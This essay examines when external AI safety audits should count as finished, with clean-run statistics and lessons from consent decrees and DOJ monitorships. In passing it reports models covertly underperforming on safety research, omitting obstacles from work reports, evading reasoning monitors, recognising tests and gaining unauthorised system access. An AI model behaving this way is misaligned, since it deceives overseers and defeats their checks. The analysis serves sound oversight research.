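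Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would stop developers from choosing whichever auditor accepts the weakest contract. Until such a body exists, a contract could require that any successor get at least the access its predecessor had. This would make dismissal less useful as a way of narrowing an audit, though it would not guarantee a competent successor.

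Requiring a shareholder vote to dismiss an AI developer's external auditor would add limited protection. American law does not require one for financial auditors, and an AI developer's shareholders may want a launch as much as its managers do. Investors have good reason to protect a financial auditor because they lose money when it misses fraud, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares and would have no vote.

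The closest substitute is the European rule that a company and its auditor must each explain an early exit to a public authority. Developers could agree to have the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart act as that authority. The chosen body could not veto a dismissal, but it would receive both explanations and could ask who was taking over the unfinished work.

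## When a finding counts as fixed and an audit as finished

An audit can count as finished when the auditor delivers its report, when the developer says it has fixed the findings, when the auditor verifies the fixes, or when the fixes have held for an agreed time. Months can pass between one of these points and the next. If the contract's only wording is "on completion," each side can pick the meaning that suits it when deciding whether a departing auditor has left work unfinished.

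| What "finished" means | Evidence needed | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has delivered its report | The report, with its scope, its date and a list of what the auditor could not examine | The developer narrows the scope in advance |
| The developer says it has fixed the findings | A written answer to each finding: what changed, when, and in which systems | The developer fixes the auditor's one example and leaves the general weakness, or rewrites the claim instead of the system |
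| The auditor has verified the fixes | Access to the repaired system, a repeat of the original test, and new variations on it | The developer offers a test copy, or finishes the repair after the auditor's access has ended |
| The fixes have held for a set time | Records of real use, and proof that someone was looking for failures throughout | The developer looks less hard, defines failure narrowly, or restarts the period until one happens to be clean |

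Auditors have their own reasons to stop once they deliver their report. Few people can do this work, and rechecking old problems takes time away from looking for new ones. A sensible agreement would therefore make the standard for a fix depend on the severity of the finding. A wrong number in a document can count as fixed when the developer says so, but a hole in the system that monitors a developer's AI agents should remain an open finding until the auditor has tried to get through it again.

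### A promise that nobody can finish

A commitment's wording also needs to make clear what would satisfy it, and the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 did not. One was to outside testing of their models, and the companies intended to follow all eight until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments. Because the wording was unclear, the study broke it into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

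OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 54%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. A zero on a question meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it scored the same as one that did not protect them. Companies could therefore raise their scores most easily by publishing more.

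OpenAI's score of 83% did not measure how much of the work it had finished. One of the 30 questions asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which no company can finish doing. A company could also earn the point for outside testing in 2024 and drop its testers in 2025, and it would be unclear from the commitment's wording whether the company had broken its promise or completed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that it has been met.

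### What changed after METR's reviews of Anthropic

An audit of a document can go through several rounds without reaching a clear end. In March 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the original text of 11 February, and the other covered a revised draft that METR received on 3 March. METR advised readers to use the first. That was good advice, because if an auditor publishes only its review of the corrected draft, the public doesn't learn what the developer got wrong.

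METR published the second review before Anthropic had updated the public report. It expected the public version to match the March draft in content, and promised another review if any difference materially affected its opinions. It made the same promise in May, after reviewing the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's list of updates shows no further review of either text. METR may have compared the final versions and found nothing worth reporting, but readers cannot know that without a statement from METR, and one dated sentence confirming the comparison would have been enough.

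The May review also shows why editing a document fixes some findings and not others. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey about how well its models could do research, an error Anthropic could correct quickly. METR also thought that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up AI research substantially long before automating it completely. Editing the report could not enlarge a survey that staff had already answered. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to allow for Anthropic's expected changes, but still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

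Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. If the audit had counted as finished once METR accepted that conclusion, Anthropic would have been done in May without fixing its weakest evidence. An agreement should therefore require each finding to be closed separately.

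Anthropic's next risk report came out in August, and METR reviewed two of its chapters under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal text, and they called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi described what was apparently this review as questioning the methods but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer who sees only the developer's text can check that it describes a fix, but needs access to the system to check that the fix works.

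METR had that kind of access for the November review, with a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR also found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. By November, the main subject of the audit was the possibility that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May, an accusation that could have been mistaken for a complaint about drafting.

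Anthropic has not yet responded in full. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details could help rivals go faster. He has a point, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders who cannot read a finding cannot judge whether a fix resolves it, so they will depend on METR to return and report whether it does.

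A developer can also close a finding by changing the standard. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. The biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help an attacker and now covers only those that can substitute for scarce human expertise, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold, particularly a vague one, but an auditor should judge a finding against the standard in force at the time and say separately whether the model would pass the new one.

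### OpenAI's unverified patches

METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, published a summary of their test of OpenAI's internal monitoring and said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. By the time the summary came out on 22 October, OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards.

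OpenAI was probably telling the truth when it said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected production safeguards. A company has little reason to leave known holes in its monitoring, especially after the Hugging Face attack. But an engineer can honestly believe that a patch works when it blocks only the route the testers took. The testers are the best people to discover this, because they know which other routes they considered. OpenAI's statement also didn't cover the other findings, which may have concerned parts of the system not yet in use or may still be unfixed.

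The public cannot determine this because only OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for getting past a monitoring system, but the reviewers could still have published a list with no technical content that gave each finding a number, a severity and a label of open, reported fixed or verified. Readers would then have known how much of the work OpenAI's statement covered.

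Verification would also have had to account for changes to the monitoring. The researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. A patch that was effective in August might fail after the next expansion. A proper check would repeat the original tests on the system in actual use, try variations on them, and record which version the testers saw.

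The same two people could probably have done this in a few days, since they already knew the system. If they could not return, OpenAI could have asked a separate internal team to rerun the tests and sent the reviewers the records. Those records would be weaker evidence, because the developer chooses what to run and send, but they would be better than a statement alone. The check would fit well in METR and OpenAI's proposed second assessment.

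### How many clean runs it takes

Even a verified fix can fail later, so an agreement might require a clean period, during which nobody finds a failure. The mathematics of clean periods is simple and rather discouraging. Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in any one run, where a run is one task carried out by an AI agent. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

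*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. To find the bound, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p ≈ 3/n.*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Suppose the auditor can review 2,000 runs a week and the developer brings out a new model every eight weeks:

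| Reviewed runs, no failures | Time needed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 week | 1 in 667 |
| 16,000 | 8 weeks | 1 in 5,333 |
| 30,000 | 15 weeks | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | Nearly 3 years | 1 in 100,000 |

By the time the next model arrives, the auditor can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,300. If the developer's agents carry out a million runs a week, that is consistent with almost 190 failures a week. If the auditor finds a single failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and supporting the target claim of 1 in 10,000 would take some 47,000 runs, or nearly 24 weeks.

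These figures assume, first, that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch half, the true bound is twice as high, and 16,000 clean runs support only 1 in 2,667. Anthropic's own searches show how failures can be missed. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the outside inquiry improved the company's own search before METR had read anything. A wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further case as serious, but even a scan of that size misses any failure that its first filter does not flag.

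The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, it wrote that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The statement was true, since the January incident happened in a test. But neither METR nor its readers could have known that transcripts nobody had searched contained a relevant failure.

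The other example is worse. For eleven months, until April 2026, an internal setting switched off Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to the Russian article, the setting also switched off logging, so the monitoring systems showed nothing wrong while contractors held 133 million conversations. Anthropic later searched those conversations and found no clear malicious use, but said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. A clean period should count only days when someone can show that the logging worked.

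The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. If the 16,000 runs consist of 800 tasks repeated 20 times each, and a model that handles a task safely once nearly always does so again, the auditor learns little more than it would from running each task once. If repeats always gave the same result, the bound would rise to 1 in 267. A developer could therefore inflate its run count by repeating tasks, without lying.

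The runs must also resemble real use, or evaluation awareness will undermine them, as it did Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. An auditor should therefore sample at random from real tasks the model has already finished. Even then, it may see few of the rare situations where a failure would matter most, such as a chance to get round a security control.

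The parties also have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure and when the test period starts. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the developer can restart the period after every failure without changing anything, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. An auditor can prevent this by counting every run since the last real repair, including the failures.

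### Why a new model restarts the count

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. When the developer replaces the model, the failure rate may change, and the formula does not justify counting the old runs. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks described as work on capabilities. The model usually gave no sign of deciding to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in thezvi, the behaviour had not appeared in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Clean runs with Sol, however many, would therefore have given false reassurance about Astra.

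Later versions can also get worse at things that earlier ones did well. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it found that they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) less well than before, and adjusted them. An auditor that had closed a finding about jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra would have needed to reopen it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own account that both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

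Restarting the count from zero with each new model may be too strict, because successive models share much of their training. Anthropic's August report relies on this when it cites experience with earlier models as one argument that the current ones are unlikely to be badly misaligned. The report also lists, among the limits of its case, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. An auditor could compromise by giving old runs partial credit. If the value of a model's clean runs halved with each new model, the total over a long unbroken series would approach 32,000 runs, enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the value fell to a quarter each time, the total would level off near 21,000, which is too few. Nobody knows the right discount, and the developer would argue for one that let it finish the audit.

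Reviewing more runs would help. At 3,750 a week, the auditor would reach 30,000 in eight weeks, and it could use AI to read them, as Anthropic did in its wider scan. But supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 in the same time would take 37,500 a week, and an AI reviewer that misses some kind of failure will miss it however many runs it reads.

This is why an audit's completion may have to depend on the developer's process for finding and fixing problems, which can outlast any one model. Courts and bank regulators also look for lasting changes in how an organisation works before they end supervision. An auditor might ask how long the developer takes to fix a serious finding, whether each model goes through the same checks before staff start using it, and whether the developer discovers its own failures before outsiders do.

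Releases alone provide too few cases for statistics. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks releases 13 in two years, and even if none has a process failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about one in five. The auditor can get more evidence by secretly adding staged incidents to the logs, perhaps 300, and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it catches all 300, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 1%. The auditor could repeat the test for every new model, because staging 300 incidents takes far less work than reviewing 30,000 runs. The result would also show how far to trust the clean runs, since it measures how many failures of that kind the reviewers would miss.

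Planted faults resemble failures the auditor has thought of, and a model may find ways of hiding that nobody staged. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so an auditor can't assume that a catch rate measured on one model will hold for the next. The developer could also warn its monitoring team that a test was coming, so the auditor would need to choose the timing and tell only one or two people at the company.

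Completion of this kind should release the developer only from findings about its process. A finding about a model's behaviour needs a different rule, because the developer can withdraw the model instead of fixing it. If an auditor finds that a model deceives its users and the developer retires it a month later, the finding is no longer urgent. The auditor should still test the successor for the same behaviour and close the finding only when the new model passes.

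## How courts decide to end supervision

American judges often decide when an organisation that broke the law no longer needs supervision. Most of the cases concern schools, prisons and police departments. Many involve a consent decree, a settlement that judges enter as a court order and supervise until they release the organisation from it.

### How a decree starts and how a party asks to leave

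A consent decree begins with a lawsuit by a government agency or a group of injured people. The two sides negotiate terms, and the judge checks that the terms are fair and lawful before signing them. The defendant often admits nothing. If it later breaks the terms, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it. Judges rely on reports from the parties and, in large cases, from a monitor, whom the defendant usually pays. They rarely inspect anything themselves.

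A decree without an end date normally lasts until the judge ends it. In federal court, a party bound by a decree can ask for release under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It must show that it has satisfied the judgment, that a court has overturned an earlier judgment on which this one rests, or that applying the order in future is "no longer equitable". The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) that each ground is enough by itself, so a party can sometimes be released without having done everything the order required. Most disputes are about the third ground.

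In 1920 the government sued the five largest American meatpackers for running a monopoly. They agreed to break it up and to stop selling 144 other products, mostly groceries. Ten years later Swift and Armour asked to sell groceries again, and a lower court let them do so wholesale. The government and the wholesale grocers appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932).

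Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a consent decree is a judicial act and not a contract, so a court can change it as events require. But he required the companies to show "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions", and they could not, because the reasons for the ban still held. They could still add groceries to their deliveries at almost no extra cost and undercut smaller rivals. Swift and Armour each had sales of more than $1 billion in 1929, while their thirteen main competitors sold $407 million between them. Two of the six participating justices dissented, pointing out that the government accepted that the packers now competed with one another.

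### Oklahoma City and good faith

Oklahoma City segregated its schools by race starting in 1907, when Oklahoma became a state. Black families sued in 1961, and in 1972 a judge ordered the school board to bus children across the city to integrate the schools. In 1977 he granted the board's request to close the case, in an order that praised the board but did not clearly cancel the busing plan. In 1985 the board sent its youngest pupils back to neighbourhood schools. As a result, 11 of the 64 elementary schools were more than 90% black, and 22 others were more than 90% non-black.

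The families returned to court, and the two sides argued for years over whether the 1977 order had ended the decree. In *Board of Ed. of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it had not, because both sides are entitled to a fairly precise statement that a decree is over. An AI developer and its auditor could have the same dispute if the auditor's last letter said only that the work had gone well.

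The justices also refused to apply the meatpackers' test to schools. The packers had agreed to stay out of the grocery business permanently, but courts had always meant to supervise schools only until the schools had repaired the harm. A judge should ask whether the school board had complied in good faith since the decree began, and whether it had removed the effects of past discrimination as far as practicable. The second question covers staff, transport, activities and buildings, as well as which children attend which school.

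A judge need not accept a school board's promise to obey the law. But many years of compliance are evidence that it will keep obeying, and the members who broke the law will probably have left by then. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, gave more weight to the board's earlier record of resisting the courts. He would have kept the decree as long as one-race schools persisted and the board had a feasible way to avoid them. The lower courts applied the majority's test and released the board.

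The same disagreement could arise if a developer had taken every practicable step its auditor recommended and its models still sometimes deceived users. The majority's test favours releasing the developer from the audit because it has done what it could. Marshall's approach would keep the audit going as long as the harm continued and a feasible remedy remained.

### A Boston jail that was too small

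Inmates sued over conditions at Boston's Charles Street Jail, built in 1848, and in 1979 officials agreed to a decree requiring a new jail with 309 single cells. They expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and construction had not started by 1984. A judge then allowed a larger jail, as long as each prisoner still had his own cell. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The judge applied the meatpackers' test and refused.

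In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), according to the text on FindLaw, the Supreme Court told the trial judge to use a more flexible test when reconsidering a request to change a court decree. The party that wants a change must prove that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the change it proposes must fit the new circumstances. A judge might agree if new facts make the decree much harder to obey, an unforeseen obstacle makes it unworkable, or enforcing it would harm the public.

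The Court set limits on this flexibility. A party cannot have a decree changed just because its terms have become inconvenient, and it ordinarily cannot rely on a change in circumstances that it expected when it signed. A party that did expect the change has a heavy burden to show that it agreed in good faith and made a reasonable effort to comply. A judge who modifies a decree should not cut it down to the legal minimum.

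The Boston decree concerned a public institution. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997), an article on antitrust decrees, reports that lower courts disagreed about whether the flexible test applied beyond such institutions. A company under a decree might therefore have faced either the meatpackers' test or the flexible one, depending on the court.

### Release in stages

DeKalb County, in suburban Atlanta, closed its officially black schools in 1969 under a consent order. Black children made up 5.6% of its pupils that year and 47% by 1986, when the county asked to be released from court supervision. At that time, half of the black pupils attended schools that were more than 90% black. Between 1975 and 1980, about 64,000 black people moved into the south of the county and about 37,000 white people moved out.

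The district judge found that migration, not school policy, explained the imbalance. He ended supervision of pupil assignment, transport, buildings and extracurricular activities, but kept it for teacher assignment, spending and the quality of education. An appeals court objected that the county had to meet every standard at the same time, for several years, before he could end supervision in any area.

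The Supreme Court sided with the judge in *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), which FindLaw reproduces. A court can withdraw from one area at a time, after considering three things:

- whether the county has complied fully in that area,
- whether the court needs to keep control there in order to fix the other areas, and
- whether the county has shown good faith towards the whole decree.

The second condition matters most for AI audits, because one safeguard often depends on another. If a developer asks to end outside checks on its jailbreak defences while its logs are still unreliable, the auditor should refuse, since nobody can tell from those logs whether the defences are working.

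The remaining areas of DeKalb's school system stayed under court supervision for another four years. Judge William O'Kelley released the county in June 1996, ten years after it had asked for release, according to Education Week's *Equity & Diversity* (1996). He wrote that no court could erase the history of segregation, but that this history alone could not keep driving education policy.

### Whether the aim has been durably met

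In 2000, after a trial, a federal judge found that Arizona was failing pupils in the town of Nogales who were still learning English, because the state's extra funding for them was unrelated to the cost of teaching them. Arizona did not appeal, but it missed later deadlines and was fined more than $20 million, though an appeals court later cancelled the fines. The legislature raised the funding in 2006, but the lower courts held that this was still not enough and refused to release the state from supervision.

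By then Arizona had adopted a different method of teaching English, federal money had increased, and a new superintendent in Nogales had cut class sizes and improved teacher quality. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had been wrong to focus on whether the state had fixed its funding, because the law only required it to help these pupils overcome the language barrier. If the state had done that by other means, and the remedy was durable, keeping the order in force would be improper. The lower courts then reconsidered the case and found for the state.

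The ruling separates an order's aim from its method. That would help a developer whose agreement required it to employ twenty people to read transcripts, if an automated monitor later caught more problems. But the justices did not say how long a remedy must last to be durable. Kelley, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes confusion among lower courts about what "durable remedy" means, when a party must show one, and whether the ruling covers consent decrees.

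### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

In the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, Congress made decrees against prisons and jails much easier to end. A prison or jail can ask a federal court to end a decree two years after the judge approved it, and again one year after each refusal. The judge must end it unless the evidence shows a "current and ongoing" violation of prisoners' federal rights. Even then, the judge can keep only the parts that are necessary, narrowly drawn and the least intrusive way to correct the violation. If the judge has not ruled within 30 days, or 90 with an extension, the decree stops operating until the judge rules.

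Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act, a prison seeking to end court supervision does not have to show that anything has changed. Courts have generally held that a past violation, or a risk of a future one, does not justify keeping the order. The Boston jail decree ended under the Act after a federal appeals court in 1997 rejected the inmates' argument that the Act was unconstitutional.

Appeals courts disagree about who must prove the violation. Several put the burden on the prisoners, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires the prison to show that no violation remains. The answer decides what happens when the evidence is unclear:

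| Test | Who must prove what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | The company: grievous wrong from new and unforeseen conditions | The decree continues |
| Dowell and Freeman | The school board: good-faith compliance, and past effects removed as far as practicable, in one area or all | Supervision continues |
| Rufo | The party seeking a change: a significant change in facts or law, and a proposal that fits it | The terms stay as they are |
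| Horne | The party seeking release: changed conditions, such as a durable remedy reached by any means | The order continues |
| Prison Act, most appeals courts | The prisoners: a current violation | The order ends |
| Prison Act, Ninth Circuit | The prison: no current violation | The order continues |

In a hypothetical example, 100 prisons ask for release, 30 of them are still violating prisoners' rights, and the records correctly settle whether a prison is violating rights in half of each group. If the prison must prove that it is complying, the judge keeps 35 lawful prisons under supervision because they lack proof, and releases no violators. If the prisoners must prove that violations continue, the judge releases 15 violators and keeps no lawful prisons under supervision. Better records would reduce the errors under either rule. If they settled nine cases in ten in each group, the judge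 would wrongly keep 7 prisons under the first rule and wrongly release 3 under the second.

An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models, and bearing the burden of proof gives it a reason to produce that evidence. If the auditor bears the burden instead, the developer gains by producing as little as possible, and an auditor whose access has already ended has almost no chance of proving a current problem.

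### What happened after release

The best evidence on backsliding comes from schools. Sean Reardon of Stanford University and his colleagues built a database of 483 districts that had at least 2,000 pupils and were under court supervision in 1990, according to the Stanford Center for Education Policy Analysis' *Schools resegregate after being freed from judicial oversight, Stanford study shows*. By 2009 as few as 268 were still under orders, according to The Hechinger Report's *Was Brown v. the Board a Failure*, so courts had released about 215.

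*Brown Fades* (2012) compared segregation in the released districts, before and after release, with the trend in districts still under orders. It reported that segregation rose gradually after release relative to the other districts, with larger increases in the South, in elementary grades, and in districts where segregation had been low before release.

Comparing released districts with those still under court supervision matters because migration like DeKalb's can raise segregation in both, whatever a court does. The comparison does not remove every difference between the two groups, because judges did not choose at random which districts to release, and a board that wanted its neighbourhood schools back had more reason to ask for release.

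A second study, the Federal Reserve working paper *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz 2005), similarly found that dismissing a desegregation plan led to a gradual, moderate increase in segregation. More black pupils also dropped out after dismissal, but only outside the South. Reardon described his own findings more strongly, telling Stanford that the districts were becoming much more segregated than they had been 20 years earlier, though not as segregated as before the Supreme Court outlawed school segregation in 1954. Both studies found that the change was slow, so a single check a year after release would have missed most of it.

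There is less evidence on police departments, but it is somewhat more encouraging. Pittsburgh accepted a consent decree with the US Justice Department in 1997, and a judge lifted most of it in 2002. About a year later, Davis, Henderson and Ortiz of the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit research group, interviewed officials, surveyed officers and residents, and studied police records. They reported in *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (2005) that the department had kept most of the reforms, including a computer system that flags officers whose records suggest problems.

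But this was one city after one year, and the chief who had carried out the reforms was still in charge. Joshua Chanin's comparison of several departments, published in *Police Quarterly* in 2015, found that reforms lasted better in some places than in others. Pittsburgh's early success may therefore have depended more on its chief than on its decree. An auditor considering whether to release a developer from supervision should ask whether the developer's safety practices would last if the person who built them left.

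### The case against long decrees

In the Arizona case, Justice Samuel Alito gave several reasons for courts to end supervision promptly. Conditions and ideas about how to solve the problem change over the years. A federal order to spend money on one programme takes it from others, and local voters cannot reverse that choice. Officials may also welcome a lawsuit, because a ruling against them secures a budget they could not get from the legislature and commits their successors to the same policy.

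Critics add that monitors have a stake in prolonging supervision, since certifying full compliance ends their own contracts. They often cite police reform in Oakland, California, where a 2003 settlement meant to last about five years was still under court oversight two decades later. In 2021 the Justice Department responded to such complaints about police decrees by promising caps on monitors' fees, limits on their terms, and a hearing after five years at which a city could argue for release.

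Defenders of long decrees reply that many last because the defendants were slow. Oklahoma City's board resisted for eleven years before the 1972 order, and Boston had not started building its jail five years after promising it. Officials who complain about their predecessors' promises can ask a judge to modify them. A monitor's fees are a real problem, but ending supervision on a fixed date would reward a defendant who simply waited. The stronger complaint is about orders that require a particular method, like Arizona's funding formula, and stay in force after the reason for it is gone.

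Most arguments against long decrees do not apply to an AI developer. The Supreme Court wanted to return schools to local control because citizens have a right to govern them, but voters do not elect the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer can fairly object to the cost of supervision and to rules that no longer suit its technology. An agreement can address both objections by allowing changes.

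An auditor's incentives also differ from a court monitor's when the developer chooses the auditor and can usually drop it. The auditor may be tempted to find compliance too early, in the hope of being invited back.

### What a private agreement can borrow

A developer and its auditor could write most of these tests into a contract. They could state the aim separately from the method, as the Arizona ruling suggests, and require the developer to prove that it has met the aim for an agreed period. They could end supervision area by area, unless the auditor still needs one area to check another. A clause on changed circumstances should list the events that both sides already expect and say that these do not excuse the developer from its promise. The list should include the release of a more capable model, because every developer plans to release one.

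Only part of the two-year rule for prisons is worth adopting for AI audits. A regular right to ask for release would reassure a developer that fears a permanent commitment. But the developer should bear the burden of proof each time, and the auditor should keep its access until someone has decided the request.

Replacing the judge is much harder. Neither side pays the judge or can dismiss them, and a judge can compel evidence, punish a breach and keep a public file. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings courts will usually enforce, could settle disputes over releasing the developer from its commitments. But the proceedings are usually private, and an arbitrator acts only when one of the parties asks. If the developer and the auditor both want to stop, neither will ask, so a contract that requires a trustee's consent would be a better safeguard.

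A judge's supervision can fail too, and a decree is weaker when the party that won it no longer wants it. A 1966 desegregation order in Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, stayed open until 2025, although the judge in charge had died in 1975 and the court seems to have lost track of the case. The Justice Department, which had brought the suit to integrate the schools, then joined the state in ending the case.

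The 1996 Act also lets prisoners and prisons settle privately outside its limits, but if the prison breaks the agreement, the federal court's only remedy is to revive the lawsuit. A voluntary audit commitment usually lacks even that threat, because there is no lawsuit to revive. But if California's case against OpenAI ended in a consent judgment that required outside audits, OpenAI would need a judge's permission to stop them early.

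## Fixed terms, extensions and early release under regulators

Prosecutors and regulators also decide when to end a company's supervision, usually without a judge. Some release the company on a date fixed at the start, while others wait until it has shown that the problem is gone. Most of the AI pilots of 2026 have fixed end dates. Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI, for example, ends after four months whatever Apollo finds.

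### Monitors and terms at the Justice Department

The US Justice Department often settles a criminal case against a company without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge or drop one they have filed. The company pays a penalty, improves its controls and reports to prosecutors for a fixed term. Some companies must also pay for a monitor.

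Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's Criminal Division, revised the rules on monitors and terms in May 2025. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), he told prosecutors deciding whether to require a monitor to consider how much a repeat offence would harm American interests, whether another regulator can do the job, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test its own controls. He added that executives must certify at the end of every agreement, under penalty of law, that the programme works. He thought this requirement gave them a strong incentive to comply even without a monitor.

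The company pays the monitor but does not control the choice. It nominates three to five candidates and names a favourite. Prosecutors interview them, a committee votes, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve the winner. Each candidate certifies that it has no relationship with the company, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for two years after the job ends. Replacements go through the same procedure, so a company could not simply swap a strict monitor for a friendly one. Faculty would probably be ineligible to monitor Anthropic under these rules, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

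The memo also caps monitors' hourly rates and requires prosecutors to approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work. This protects companies from inflated bills, but a monitor who finds something unexpected must therefore ask for more money before spending much time on it.

Galeotti (2025) issued a second memo on the same day, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, which told prosecutors to keep terms to three years or less except in "exceedingly rare cases". He also ordered a review of existing agreements to see which could end early. The factors included how long the company had served, how far its risks had fallen, how mature its compliance programme was, and whether it had reported its own misconduct.

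Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists early releases in 2025 for ABB, Honeywell, Stericycle and Albemarle, and reports that the Criminal Division imposed no new monitors that year. The average settlement term fell from 33.0 months in 2024 to 28.2 in 2025. Gibson Dunn defends companies in such cases and takes credit for persuading the department to allow more self-monitoring, but its count relies on public documents.

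In March 2025, prosecutors ended both monitorships of Glencore, a commodities trader convicted of bribery and market manipulation. The monitorships had been due to run until 2026. The Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025), filed in one of the two cases, gives no reason beyond the government's "sole discretion". Compliance Week suggested that Glencore might have met certain targets, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*, senior officials heard companies and their monitors separately during the wider review, which was fair to both. But they also paused the monitors' work, so the monitors could not gather new evidence while officials decided whether to keep them.

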